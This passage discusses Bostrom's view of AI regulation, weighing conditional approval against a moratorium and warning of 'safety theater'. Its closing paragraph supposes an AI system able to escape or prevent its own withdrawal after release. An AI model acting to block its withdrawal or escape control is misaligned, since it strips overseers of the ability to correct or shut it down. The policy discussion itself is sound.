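Bostrom thinks that approving only systems that meet safety standards could in theory be better than a moratorium, but that sensible criteria may be hard to specify precisely. He worries that bad regulation would produce "safety theater", in which developers fill in forms and neglect useful research. Development might also move to less careful countries, or to military programmes if the rules exempted national security. Conditional approval with fixed dates and published criteria would be less likely than an open-ended pause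 to become a permanent ban, but it still wouldn't constrain developers outside the regulator's reach.

Conditional approval works only if people can survive a failure and reverse it. It could suit a model that runs on its developer's servers and is too weak to escape. But if a system might be able to prevent its own withdrawal, a confirmatory trial after release is no protection, so the developer would have to provide the stronger evidence before deployment.
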